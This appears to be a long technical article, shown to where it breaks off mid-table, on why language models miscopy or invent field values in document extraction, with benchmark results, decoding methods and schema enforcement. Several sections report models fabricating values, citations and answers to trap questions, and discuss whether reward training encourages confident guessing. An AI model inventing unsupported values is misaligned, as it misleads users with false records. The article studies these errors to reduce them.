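If a tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, the invoice number 7300418826015594 becomes 730, 041, 882, 601, 559 and 4. The wrong version, 7300418862015594, swaps an adjacent 2 and 6. A reader would see this as one slip, but the model has to choose two wrong tokens, 886 for 882 and 201 for 601. Nothing about the language makes 882 more likely than 886, so the right choice depends entirely on the invoice.

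Every extra token is another chance to go wrong. If each token has the same probability p of being right, and errors are independent, the probability of a perfect copy of n tokens is:

P(perfect copy) = pⁿ

If a model has a 0.999 chance of copying each token correctly, independently of the others, it copies 6 tokens perfectly 99.4% of the time, 300 tokens 74% of the time, and 1,000 tokens 37% of the time. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses this effect to explain why models reliably copied short lists of data into a program but rarely got long ones completely right. It adds that training models to be helpful and concise may also encourage them to summarise or reorganise material instead of repeating it.

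Errors are in fact more likely where the source has something unusual, and they are not independent of each other. A logit can be simplified as the sum of two parts, one from general knowledge of the language and one from copying. In the earlier example, "in" had a logit of 6 and "ine" had 5. Suppose general knowledge gives "in" only 2, because "Marine" is a more common word than "Marin", and copying adds 4. If the copying part fell to 2.5, perhaps because the invoice was in the middle of a long file, "in" would have 4.5, less than the 5 for "ine". Greedy decoding would then write "Halden Marine AS" every time.

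The tendency towards the usual form is often helpful. Garg and Beck (2026) tested five language models on questions with scrambled letters inside words, deleted words and other changes in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*. The models often still gave the right answer, and scrambled spelling did less damage than deleted words. This tolerance for misspelling helps a user who makes a typing error, but in extraction the odd spelling may be the right value. Garg and Beck scored answers to questions, not copies of the damaged text, so their results show only that models can work around unusual spelling.

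A direct instruction does not always stop a model from changing the text it copies. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), the task was to modernise the spelling of early modern English but leave proper names unchanged, and one error was that a name was modernised anyway. In tests of an extraction system called SafePassage, 5 to 10% of quoted passages were not verbatim, often because the model had corrected scanning errors.

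### Text that repeats

Copying by matching can also select the wrong value when the same text occurs in several places. "NOK" comes before both amounts on the invoice, so a match on that token alone would make both 18,400.00 and 23,000.00 more likely. The model has to use the wider context, such as "Total incl. 25% VAT", to pick the right one. This is one plausible cause of misplaced values.

Much stronger models than those in the head experiments also have this difficulty. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on repeating strings made of two symbols and on turning lists of 200 to 500 measurements into Python lists. All three often failed, and accuracy fell well below 50% on many of the longer inputs. To test the effect of repetition, the researchers built 1,000-symbol strings by repeating a short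 block and then changing some symbols at random. The models copied a string correctly less often when more of its repeats were left intact.

Wen and colleagues contrast two ways a model could copy. It could track its position and write the 40th symbol of the source as the 40th symbol of the copy. Or it could search the source for the last few symbols it wrote and write what comes next, which fails if that sequence occurs in several places. The attention weights of a small transformer they trained showed a mixture of both. The researchers also proved that a two-layer transformer can copy by position, so they attribute copying errors more to what models learn in training than to a basic limit of the design.

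Random text is much easier to copy than repetitive text because even a short stretch is usually unique. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models copied random letters almost perfectly but often failed on long runs of one letter. Asked for 300 copies of "b", Qwen3.5 wrote 79,984 characters. One OpenAI tokeniser turns those 300 letters into 75 identical tokens, so a model using it has to stop after the right number with nothing in the nearby text to mark its place. Few field values contain runs like that, but long tables of measurements do repeat themselves, and the list-conversion test resembles a real extraction task.

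### A benchmark for exact copying

*When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures copying from more realistic documents, using a benchmark of four tasks. In the first, the model finds clauses in a contract by their headings and returns them in JSON (141 test examples). In the second, it quotes a passage on methods or results from a scientific article (145). In the third, it briefly explains a block of Python code and then reproduces it (229). In the fourth, it repeats a long random key like those computers use to log in to each other (250).

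Scoring is by exact match, so every character of an answer must agree with the reference, apart from blank lines, spaces at either end and some differences in the spacing of code. The researchers tested three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-8B, with greedy decoding. They also fine-tuned each model, training it further on examples of the task.

| Task | Small models, average | Same models after fine-tuning | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no fine-tuning |
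|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses | 13.7% | 95.0% | 56.0% |
| Scientific passages | 62.3% | 90.6% | 77.2% |
| Code | 76.9% | 98.3% | 97.4% |
| Random keys | 54.5% | 81.3% | 99.2% |
| Average | 51.9% | 91.3% | 82.5% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest average of the three models tested through their makers' services. The other two, GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, are small models from 2025, so the benchmark does not measure how well the strongest models of late 2026 copy.

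The scores also can't be read as error rates for ordinary fields. The passages are often over a hundred tokens long, and one wrong character fails the whole answer, while a supplier's name gives a model far fewer chances to make a mistake. A contract answer can also contain several clauses. If each answer had four, as in the paper's printed example, and errors were independent, a score of 13.7% would mean that about 61% of the individual clauses were right.

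Zhang and colleagues describe three types of error:

- **A wrong token inside the passage.** In one random key, a model wrote "Ipv" where the source had "IPv" and copied the surrounding characters correctly.
- **Running past the end.** The model keeps copying the source after the requested passage is over.
- **Stopping early.** Asked for a full laboratory procedure, a model stopped after the first sentence, which ended with a supplier's address in brackets, and left out the sentence about control cells.

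A model copying the supplier name from the invoice could run past the end and write something like "Halden Marin AS Invoice no.", or stop early and write "Halden Marin". A substring test would accept the shortened name because it appears in the document.

### The source margin

To see how close the model came to the right choice, Zhang and colleagues compared the logit of the next source token, s, with that of its strongest rival:

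source margin = z_s − max z_v, over all tokens v other than s

The margin is the logit for "in", the token that matches the source, minus the logit for "ine". It is 1 when the logits are 6 and 5, and −0.5 when they are 4.5 and 5. Greedy decoding follows the source when the margin is positive and departs from it when the margin is negative.

The margin should turn negative at the end of the passage being copied. "Invoice no." follows "Halden Marin AS" in the source, but after the name the model should write the quotation mark that closes the JSON value. If "Invoice" has a logit of 5.2 and the quotation mark has a logit of 5, the margin is still positive, at 0.2, and the model keeps copying past the end of the name.

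In Qwen3-8B, most correctly copied tokens had large positive margins, while errors had margins near zero. These were typically just below zero for wrong tokens inside a passage and just above it for tokens past the end. The signs follow from greedy decoding, since a model can leave the source only when the margin is negative and copy past the end only when it is positive. The small size of the margins is more informative, because it means the correct token usually scored only slightly lower than the chosen one, and a small change in the scores could have changed the result.

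The difficulty is knowing which way to push. Raising every source token's logit a little would repair some wrong tokens but make the model run past the end more often. A margin near zero therefore marks a doubtful token without showing whether the model should follow the source or leave it. (The paper's own decoding method, CopyGen, trains a small added network to make that choice.)

### Failure to copy, or a different idea of the answer

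The models may already have been able to copy the contract clauses, despite their low scores. Fine-tuning raised the average score from 13.7% to 95.0% with one pass through only 658 examples. Such brief training seems more likely to have taught the models where a clause should begin and end, and how to lay out the JSON, than to have taught them to copy.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results support this explanation. The model got 99.2% of the random keys right, even though they should be the hardest text to reproduce, because one part of a key doesn't help to predict the next. It got only 56.0% of the contract answers right. In the keys task, the model has to reproduce the whole source text, so it has no boundaries to choose, while the contracts task requires particular clauses in a particular format.

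Some of the benchmark's requirements are hard to guess. In the contract example printed in the paper, a page-footer code, 201380721_5, interrupts a sentence, and the reference answer keeps it, though a careful clerk might well leave it out. In the scientific article example, the reference answer omits the source's citation "[33]", so an exact copy would fail. Fine-tuning can teach a model such conventions even when they conflict with the instruction to copy exactly. The paper does not report how common these cases are, or how many of the contract failures came from boundaries and format.

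The wording of the instructions also affects the score, though not in every task. When the researchers rephrased the instructions, Qwen3-8B's score on scientific passages changed from 77.2% to 77.9% with one version and to 55.9% with another. Its score on code ranged from 71.2% to 89.5%. On contracts it stayed between 14.9% and 16.3%, so rephrasing could not replace training examples there. The researchers did not test instructions that described the boundaries and layout in more detail.

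But format and boundaries cannot explain everything. Fine-tuning on 2,250 random keys raised Qwen3-4B only from 53.6% to 56.0%, although the same method raised it from 5.7% to 90.1% on contracts. Qwen3-8B reached 90.0% on keys and Ministral-8B 98.0%. So at least one small model had a problem with the copying itself that persisted after fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on strings of two symbols, and it still failed to copy them reliably.

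The two causes need different fixes. A clearer field description or a few examples may be enough when a model returns a clause without its heading. They are less likely to help when it changes a character in the middle of an account number, because the instruction was probably already clear.

### Documents read as images

Many systems now skip OCR and give a picture of the page to a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. One part of the model turns the image into lists of numbers, from which the language model writes text. The invoice never enters the model as text tokens, so there is no earlier "Mar" token to match. If a stain covers part of the invoice number, the image contains little information about the hidden digits, but the model can still write plausible ones.

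*Seeing is Believing?* (2025) introduced a benchmark for this problem, KIE-HVQA, in which models must extract particular details from blurred or partly covered documents such as identity cards. It aims to cover cases such as a prescription with a legible dosage unit but an illegible frequency. A model that writes "twice daily" there may have relied on what prescriptions usually contain. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) instead tests models on readable text that the researchers altered before turning it into an image. A faithful transcription has to keep the alterations, just as the record has to keep "Marin".

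Traditional OCR seems to stay closer to what is printed than vision-language models do. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) compared five open vision-language models with two traditional systems on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. When they deliberately changed characters, every vision-language model strayed further from the displayed text than either traditional system, in both languages. On real scans, the vision-language models also made errors that the traditional systems did not, such as endless repetition and text in the wrong script. These are unusual documents, and the gap may be smaller on a clean modern invoice.

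Average accuracy can hide invented text. The usual measure is the character error rate, roughly the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the length of the correct text. If a page has 2,000 characters and the model invents an eight-digit account number, this adds at most 0.4 percentage points to the error rate, but the field is useless. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) examines this problem in historical documents from Uruguay. It argues that knowledge of common language patterns helps models on clean pages but can mislead them on badly damaged ones.

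Some fluent errors depend partly on the image. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that errors that looked alike could depend on it to different degrees. They also found that adjusting the models while they were running often had opposite effects in Greek and Arabic.

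## Why models supply values the document does not give

If an invoice has no purchase-order number, the model has nothing to copy and should write null, but it may write "PO-48213" instead. A model can also replace a value in the document with one it learned in training. Both errors put unsupported values in the record, but they have different causes, and a remedy for one can make the other worse.

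### Schemas with no place for null

Once a model has written a field's name and a colon, it has to write something next, and the schema determines what is valid. Suppose the purchase-order field can hold either a string or null. The model can write null or a quotation mark, which begins a string. If null has a logit of 5 and the quotation mark has a logit of 3, null has a probability of about 88%, ignoring other tokens.

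If the schema allows only a string, software that enforces the format removes null from the choices (the next section explains how). The probability of an opening quotation mark then rises from 12% to 100%, although the invoice is the same. The model could still close the string immediately or write "N/A". But a purchase-order number usually follows a field with this name, so an invented number may well be more probable.

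Other field types make it even harder to show that a value is missing. A required number can't be an empty string, so the model has to write either 0, which looks like a real amount, or a made-up figure. If an expense category has to be "materials", "services" or "travel", the model must pick one even when the invoice fits none of them.

*Structured Outputs*, OpenAI's guide to its schema-enforcing feature, tells developers to mark every field as required, so the model returns a value for each one. Developers can make a field effectively optional by allowing null as well as the usual type. The guide warns that the model "will always try to adhere to the provided schema" and may hallucinate if the input is unrelated to the schema. It suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty values, or a particular sentence, in that case.

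An invoice with one missing field is a milder and much more common case of the same mismatch. The guide's first example extracts an event's name, date and participants from a sentence about Alice and Bob going to a science fair on Friday. The schema defines the name and date as plain strings, so it would still require a string for the date if the sentence didn't mention Friday.

A user of OpenAI's forum described an extreme case in *Structured output generating meaningless data*. GPT-5.2 filled in an invoice schema from empty input, although the instructions told it to leave the fields at their default values. The report is anecdotal, since the user saw this in OpenAI's test interface but could not reproduce it by calling the model from a program. Another user replied that the schema encourages invention because the model writes the fields in order, and each plausible entry makes another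 more likely.

That user suggested having the model choose, before it fills in any values, between a full record and a short object reporting that there isn't enough information. OpenAI's feature does not accept alternatives at the top level of a schema, so the developer has to put them inside a field.

### Permission to leave a field empty

Models do not always return null when they are allowed to. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models to classify 200 microbes with made-up names. The prompt allowed "NA" for unknown species, but the models assigned a group anyway in 33.6% of runs. The rate was 0.5% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. The models had no document to consult, so the test measured whether they would answer "NA" when they lacked the knowledge, not whether they could detect that a value was missing from a text.

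Telling a model more forcefully that it may decline to answer can have a large effect. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions. With no special instructions, they declined 4% of the time on average. When Moon added a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain", they declined 54% of the time.

But the models also held back answers that were probably right. When Moon told them to answer only if they were more than 50% likely to be correct and added the same line, they answered 7% of the questions. A separate confidence score, adjusted using the known answers, selected 46% of the questions at the same threshold, and 71% of the models' answers to those were correct. An extraction prompt that pushes hard for null could similarly reduce invented values but make the model omit values that are in the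 document, so tests of such a prompt should count both errors.

Examples in the prompt can lead a model to fill in a field that the document leaves blank. If a user includes three invoices with complete records, every purchase-order field in the examples has a number, so the model may continue the pattern. It might even copy one of the example numbers. Including a record with an empty field breaks the pattern, and Google's extraction system LMDX improved when it wrote explicit nulls for absent fields.

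Training examples can create the same expectation on a larger scale. Of the 117 publications in the 2025 update of *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, 112 developed tools for reports of randomised controlled trials. Almost all such reports describe a treatment group and a comparison group, so the training data for models built on them includes few documents where those fields should be empty. This is probably why some of these models made up trial details for other kinds of study.

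### The argument that training rewards guessing

Users can change their schemas and examples, but models may also have learned a general tendency to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that two stages of model development encourage guessing.

They begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Even if that collection contained no false statements, they argue, the model would still produce some. To show this, they compare writing true statements with the task of telling true statements from false ones. They mix valid statements with an equal number of random errors and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. If V is the set of valid statements and E is the set of plausible errors, the model counts a statement as valid when its probability is above 1/|E|. They prove that

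error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures a kind of miscalibration, the gap between the probability the model gives to the statements it counts as valid and their actual share of the training text. For facts such as birthdays, the last two terms are small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model can learn to spell because spelling has patterns, but a birthday it has never seen looks no more valid than any other date. In a simplified setting, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the pretrained model should make up at least 20% of birthdays.

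A purchase-order number has no pattern either, so an invented one can look as plausible as a real one. The extractor doesn't have to invent one, though, because null is a valid answer and the model can detect from the invoice that the number is missing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work for general readers, similarly points out that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

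The second part of the argument concerns the scores that developers try to raise. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing is therefore the better strategy whenever p is above zero. If each wrong answer instead costs L points, then

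expected score for answering = p − (1 − p)L

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for no answer and −L for a wrong one. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)L points on average, which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). So if the test designers want models to answer only above a confidence threshold t, they should set the penalty at L = t/(1 − t). Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average without a penalty, 0.2 with a penalty of 1, and −0.6 with a penalty of 3.

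Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give partial credit. The version of their paper published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on a set of factual questions. The older o4-mini ranked slightly above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, even though more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

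They also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of 2025. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced both wrong and right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated how the test penalised errors, models scored better with the safeguard than without it at every penalty.

Kalai and colleagues argue that supplying documents does not remove the incentive to guess. If a search turns up no answer, guessing still scores better on average than reporting that none was found.

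### How far the argument applies to extraction

This argument is weaker for field extraction than for a quiz, because when a field is absent, the reference answer is null and a model that writes null gets the point. Suppose a model's scores imply a 60% chance that the invoice has no purchase-order number and a 30% chance that the model's best candidate is right. Writing the candidate would earn 0.3 points on average in either setting. Answering "I don't know" would earn nothing in a quiz, but writing null would earn 0.6 in extraction.

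Accuracy scores can even favour null too much when most fields are empty, as in Goh and Mueller's 56-field schema. But the model again has an incentive to guess if a benchmark scores only the fields that have values, or if a value is present but illegible, because null can never match the reference in either case.

If the scoring argument explains why extractors invent values, it is probably because models learned to guess on other tasks and do the same during extraction. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) suggests another cause. Many models are trained against a reward model, a program that learned from human ratings to predict which answers people prefer. Raters often prefer confident answers, so a plausible made-up answer can earn a higher reward than "I don't know".

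Evidence that rewards cause models to make up values is still incomplete. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked open models 900 questions about court cases, science and medicine, a third of which had no correct citation. The rate of made-up citations was 4.8% in models that had only been pretrained and 56.7% in models with further training. Asking for citations also increased fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in the further-trained models than in the others. A request for a citation is much like a required field, since in both cases the model is asked for an item whether or not one exists.

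But Naboulsi had predicted that further training would increase fabrication most where the temptation was greatest, and it didn't. The models may also have made up citations just because they had learned to follow instructions and were told to provide citations. Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". A firmer answer would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

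Researchers have also tested the proposed remedy of stating the penalty or threshold in the prompt. The four leading models in the study by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than a model that never answered.

Moon's smaller models hardly responded to the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made them abstain more often. With "I abstain" available as a reply, their abstention rate instead fell by 0.8 points, though it had little room to rise from about 93%. Without that reply available, the rate started at 24% and still fell, by 5.5 points. According to Moon's summary of earlier work, *I-CALM* (2026) found that rewarding abstention changed models' behaviour much more than penalising errors.

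Moon also trained one model, OLMo 3 7B, to abstain according to the stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, the model answered about 1% of questions, but it answered more than 93% when Moon added an unrelated request to keep the reply to a few words. An instruction such as "fill in the field only if you are 90% sure" therefore seems to give weak control, at least for small models.

A program can instead apply the threshold to a confidence score after the model has answered. Raising the threshold then never increases the number of answers. But the score still has to suit the material. When Moon adjusted it on one set of trivia questions and used it on another about less well-known subjects, the result at a threshold of 0.75 was worse than simply offering the option "I abstain". A user who wants to reject extracted values below some score should set the threshold using checked examples from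 their own documents.

### Questions that the documents cannot answer

Researchers need to know for certain what documents leave out to measure how often models fill the gaps. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, used a method called RIKER, in which a program creates a database of invented people, organisations and events, then uses templates to write documents from it. No language model is involved, so researchers can use the database to find the right answer to each question or confirm that there is none.

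Some of the questions ask for a fact from a single document. Others require the model to combine information from several, for example by counting or adding. The rest are trap questions, which ask about something that appears nowhere in the documents or about an optional field that a particular document leaves out. Roig defines the fabrication rate as the share of trap questions that a model gets wrong.

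The study covered 35 open models and used 172 billion tokens. Roig gave the models about 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens of text, ran them at four temperatures, and repeated each test eight times. The table shows selected results, each from the temperature and hardware that suited the model best. Results in ordinary use would usually be somewhat worse.

| Model | Single-document facts found, 32,000 tokens | Fabrication, 32,000 | Fabrication, 128,000 | Fabrication, 200,000 |
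|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 1.2% | 3.2% | Not tested |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.5% | 3.4% | 12.4% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 97.2% | 6.4% | 7.4% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 94.6% | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 94.8% | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.7% | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 49.5% | 56.7% | Not tested |

At the shortest length, the median model fabricated answers to about a quarter of the trap questions, and only seven of the 35 models stayed below 10%. Five of 26 models stayed below 10% at 128,000 tokens, and none of 11 did at 200,000 tokens, although GLM 4.5, the best model at the shorter lengths, was not tested at 200,000.

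Models usually fabricated more when the input was longer, but the increase varied widely. Qwen3 Next's fabrication rate rose by about three percentage points between the shortest and longest inputs, while GLM 4.6's rose from 7.0% to 69.5%. A few weak models fabricated less with more text, but they also became worse at finding facts. A test on short contracts could therefore badly mislead anyone extracting fields from long ones.

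Setting the temperature to 0 did not reliably reduce fabrication. In 48 of 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, a higher temperature gave the lowest fabrication rate. At temperature 0, models were also more likely to get stuck repeating themselves on long inputs.

Roig concludes that finding facts and resisting fabrication are separate abilities. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B found almost the same share of facts, but their fabrication rates were 3.4% and 49.5%. Size doesn't explain the difference well, because Llama 3.1 405B fabricated 26.5% of the time and several much smaller models did better. Roig suggests that training taught some model families to resist fabrication. This is plausible, but the study did not examine how any of them were trained.

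The two abilities are somewhat related. All seven models with fabrication rates below 10% also found more than 91% of the facts. A model probably has to search a document well before it can tell that something is missing. But many models that search well still answer when they find nothing, so a benchmark with only answerable questions would not reveal the problem.

These rates do not apply directly to filling in a schema. Roig asked separate questions, and the published fabrication rate combines questions about absent fields with questions about people and things that don't exist. A missing field in a real document could be harder to notice, because everything around it is relevant. The tests also ended around Christmas 2025 and left out the leading closed models, so they do not show how often the best models of late 2026 fabricate.

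### When the document and the model's knowledge disagree

Sometimes the document does give a value, but the model has learned a different one. The Norwegian oil company Statoil changed its name to Equinor in 2018. A record made from a 2016 Statoil invoice should name Statoil as the supplier, but a model that has seen many texts connecting the two names may write Equinor.

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this problem. If an invoice and the model's stored knowledge contain the same name, a correct answer could have come from either. Researchers use entity substitution to find out which. They choose a passage and question that the model answers correctly, replace the answer in the passage with another name of the same type, and ask again. If the model still gives the old name, it must have come from the model's memory.

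Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues introduced this test in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). In one example, they changed a passage about the First World War so that the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany. The model still answered "Germany". They summarised the results as

memorisation ratio = old answers / (old answers + substituted answers)

If a model gives the substituted name for 60 of 100 altered passages, the old name for 20 and some other name for 20, the ratio is 20/80, or 25%. The formula leaves out the third group, so the ratio can be low even when the model usually doesn't follow the passage.

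The models of that time often returned the old name, and larger models tended to do so more. Adding altered passages to the training data greatly reduced the problem and improved accuracy on unfamiliar types of question by 4% to 7%. The improvement suggests the models had learned to rely more on the passage.

Later models follow the supplied text more often, but not always. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) gave six leading models passages with altered facts, such as drug doses and Olympic records. When a model could answer correctly without the passage, it still adopted the altered answer more than 60% of the time. The paper treats this as a weakness because a search engine can return false information, but an extractor should always adopt the document's value. The models were also less likely to accept a value the further it was from the truth, so an extractor may be most likely to replace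 a document's value when that value is unusual.

Training a model to follow instructions doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) tracked how models responded during such training when the supplied text conflicted with what they had already learned. The models relied on the text more at first, then less as training continued, even though their scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. The researchers attribute the reversal partly to training examples in which the supplied text only repeats what the model has already learned, so the model is rewarded equally whether or not it uses the text.

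The altered-character tests by Karamolegkou and colleagues suggest that recent vision-language models, too, can output more probable text in place of what is printed on a scanned page.

### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues proposed in *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023), reduces the influence of stored knowledge by measuring it and subtracting it. At each step, the program runs the model once with the document in the prompt and once without it. If a token scores well only with the document, the document is probably the reason, whereas stored knowledge may explain a token that scores well in both runs.

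Let p_with(v) be the probability of token v with the document, and p_without(v) its probability without it. The method multiplies the first by the ratio of the two, raised to a power a that sets the strength of the correction:

new p(v) ∝ p_with(v) × (p_with(v) / p_without(v))^a

The symbol ∝ means that the program rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns the right-hand side into (1 + a) log p_with(v) − a log p_without(v). The logarithm of a probability is the token's logit minus a number that is the same for every token in that run, and the rescaling cancels those shared numbers. The program can therefore work directly with logits:

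new score = (1 + a) × logit with the document − a × logit without it

When a is 0, this is ordinary decoding. Suppose a is 0.5 and the model has written "Halden" and is choosing between "Marin" and "Marine", each a single token for simplicity.

| Token | Logit with invoice | Logit without invoice | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75 |
| Marine | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.5 × 2.4 − 0.5 × 2.5 = 2.35 |

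Ordinary greedy decoding would write "Marine", because 2.4 is higher than 2.0. The invoice raises the logit of "Marin" by 1.5 and slightly lowers that of "Marine", so the correction puts "Marin" ahead. Any a above 0.25 is enough. With sampling at temperature 1, and ignoring other tokens, the chance of "Marin" would rise from about 40% to about 60%, so the error would be less likely but still possible.

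Shi and colleagues reported that the method, which needs no extra training, improved LLaMA-30B's result on a substitution test by a factor of 2.9. It also raised a LLaMA model's scores for the factual accuracy of summaries by 14.3%. These early models gave less weight to the supplied text than current models do, so a current model might gain less.

The extra run requires more computation, although its prompt is much shorter without the document. The program also needs the logits for all the likely tokens from both runs. Companies that offer models over the internet often provide scores for only a few tokens, or none, so the method mainly suits open models. *DeCoRe*, one of the studies of attention heads in the previous section, uses a related subtraction. It keeps the document in both runs but disables the retrieval heads in one.

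A fixed correction can also lower accuracy when the document and the stored knowledge agree, as Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) found in *AdaCAD*. Their version sets the strength of the correction at each step according to how much the two sets of probabilities differ, so the correction is small when there is little conflict. On question-answering tests, it was about 14 percentage points more accurate on average than a version with a fixed strength.

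The formula creates two further risks in extraction. One is that the model may copy past the end of a value. Suppose it has written "Halden Marin AS" and should now close the quotation marks. The closing mark might have a logit of 5.6 with the invoice and 5.0 without it, because a JSON string has to end in either case. "Invoice", the next word on the page, might have a logit of 5.2 with the invoice and 1.0 without it. Ordinary greedy decoding would close the string. With a = 0.5, "Invoice" scores 7.3 and the closing mark 5.9, so the model would add "Invoice" to the name.

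Context-aware decoding can also fill in a field that should be null. Null may have a high logit even without the document, because it is a reasonable answer when there is no invoice to read. Suppose the invoice has no purchase-order number, and null has a logit of 4.0 for that field with the invoice and 4.5 without it, while the first digits of the invoice number have 3.5 with it and 0.5 without it. Ordinary greedy decoding would correctly write null. Context-aware decoding with a = 0.5 would score null at 3.75 and the digits at 5.0, so it would put the invoice number in the purchase-order field. These numbers are invented and don't show how often such errors would occur. It is therefore worth testing context-aware decoding on absent fields as well as on names that conflict with the model's knowledge.

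## What enforcing a format during decoding does and does not prevent

Constrained decoding prevents a model from choosing certain tokens, whereas context-aware decoding only changes token scores. Developers mostly use constrained decoding to make a model's output follow a schema, and several model providers offer it as a built-in feature. It is very good at preventing malformed records but much less effective at preventing wrong values, because a schema describes what kind of value belongs in a field and contains no information about the particular document.

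### From a schema to a list of permitted tokens

The software first compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid record. Simplified rules for part of the invoice schema might look like this:

```
record  →  { "supplier": STRING, "invoice_date": DATE,
             "purchase_order": STRING or null, ... }
DATE    →  " 4 digits - 2 digits - 2 digits "
STRING  →  " any characters "
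```

A parser, a program that checks text against a grammar, then runs alongside the model. The documentation of LLGuidance, a library from Microsoft Research that OpenAI had adopted for its own schema feature by May 2025, sets out the procedure:

1. The model computes its probabilities for the next token.
2. The parser works out which tokens could come next in a valid record, given the text so far. The resulting list of permitted and forbidden tokens is called a mask.
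3. The software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1.
4. It picks a token in the usual way, adds it to the output and updates the parser.
5. It repeats these steps until the record is complete.

If Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens, step 3 is

new p(v) = p(v) / Z if v is permitted, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the model has written "2026-" in the date field and gives "03" a probability of 0.85, "04" 0.05 and "March" 0.10. The grammar requires digits here, so the mask removes "March", leaving a total probability Z of 0.90. Dividing by Z raises the probability of "03" to 0.944 and the probability of "04", which is wrong, to 0.056.

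Enforcing a format doesn't require checking most of the vocabulary's more than 100,000 tokens individually at every step. LLGuidance stores the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same beginning share a branch. If the grammar allows only digits and the parser rejects "1e", LLGuidance can skip "1e1" and "1e2". Computing a mask takes about 50 microseconds on average, and the CPU can do it while the GPU runs the model, so enforcement adds almost no time.

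### What the invoice schema can and cannot rule out

With the mask on, the model cannot leave out a required field or a closing bracket, add a sentence before the record, or put a word where the total should be. It cannot write the date in a disallowed format, such as "14 March 2026". If the expense category has to be "materials", "services" or "travel", it cannot write "inspection".

All five errors in the invoice table are still possible. LLGuidance's rule for strings allows any characters, although a few, such as quotation marks, must be escaped in JSON. "Halden Marine AS", "PO-48213", "Norway" and the invoice number with two digits swapped are therefore as valid as the right values. The total of 18400.00 is also allowed, because it is a valid number.

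Tighter rules prevent a few more errors. A pattern that requires 16 digits would prevent the model from dropping a digit of the invoice number, but not from swapping two. A stricter date pattern could exclude month 13 but would have to accept 2026-04-13, the due date.

A closed list gives the strongest protection because it excludes every value that isn't on it, but the model can still choose the wrong item. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) shows this in a test where a model fills in the settings of a software function. Enforcing the schema eliminated made-up function names, but in some cases the model picked a permitted setting that disagreed with the reference answer. A list that lacks the right value also makes the right answer impossible, just like a required field that does not allow null.

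Enforcing a format does not even guarantee a valid record. The model can reach its maximum output length partway through, which leaves the record incomplete, with brackets still open. Providers also support only part of the JSON Schema standard, so they reject some schemas. When Ferguson and colleagues repeated their 210 extractions with the providers' enforcement features on, the 369-field schema for company filings still produced no valid records.

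### How masking distorts the choice

Masking can also make a wrong value more likely. Suppose the customer's expense categories are "hull materials", "services" and "travel", and the model is inclined to write "hull inspection", which is not on the list. It gives "hull" a probability of 0.6 and "serv" 0.4. After "hull", the mask permits only "materials", which has a probability of 0.05. After "serv", it permits only "ices", which has a probability of 0.9. Sampling with the mask therefore produces "hull materials" with a probability of 0.6, although without the mask its probability is 0.03 and that of "services" is 0.36.

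| Value | First token | Continuation | Whole value |
|---|---|---|---|
| hull materials | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
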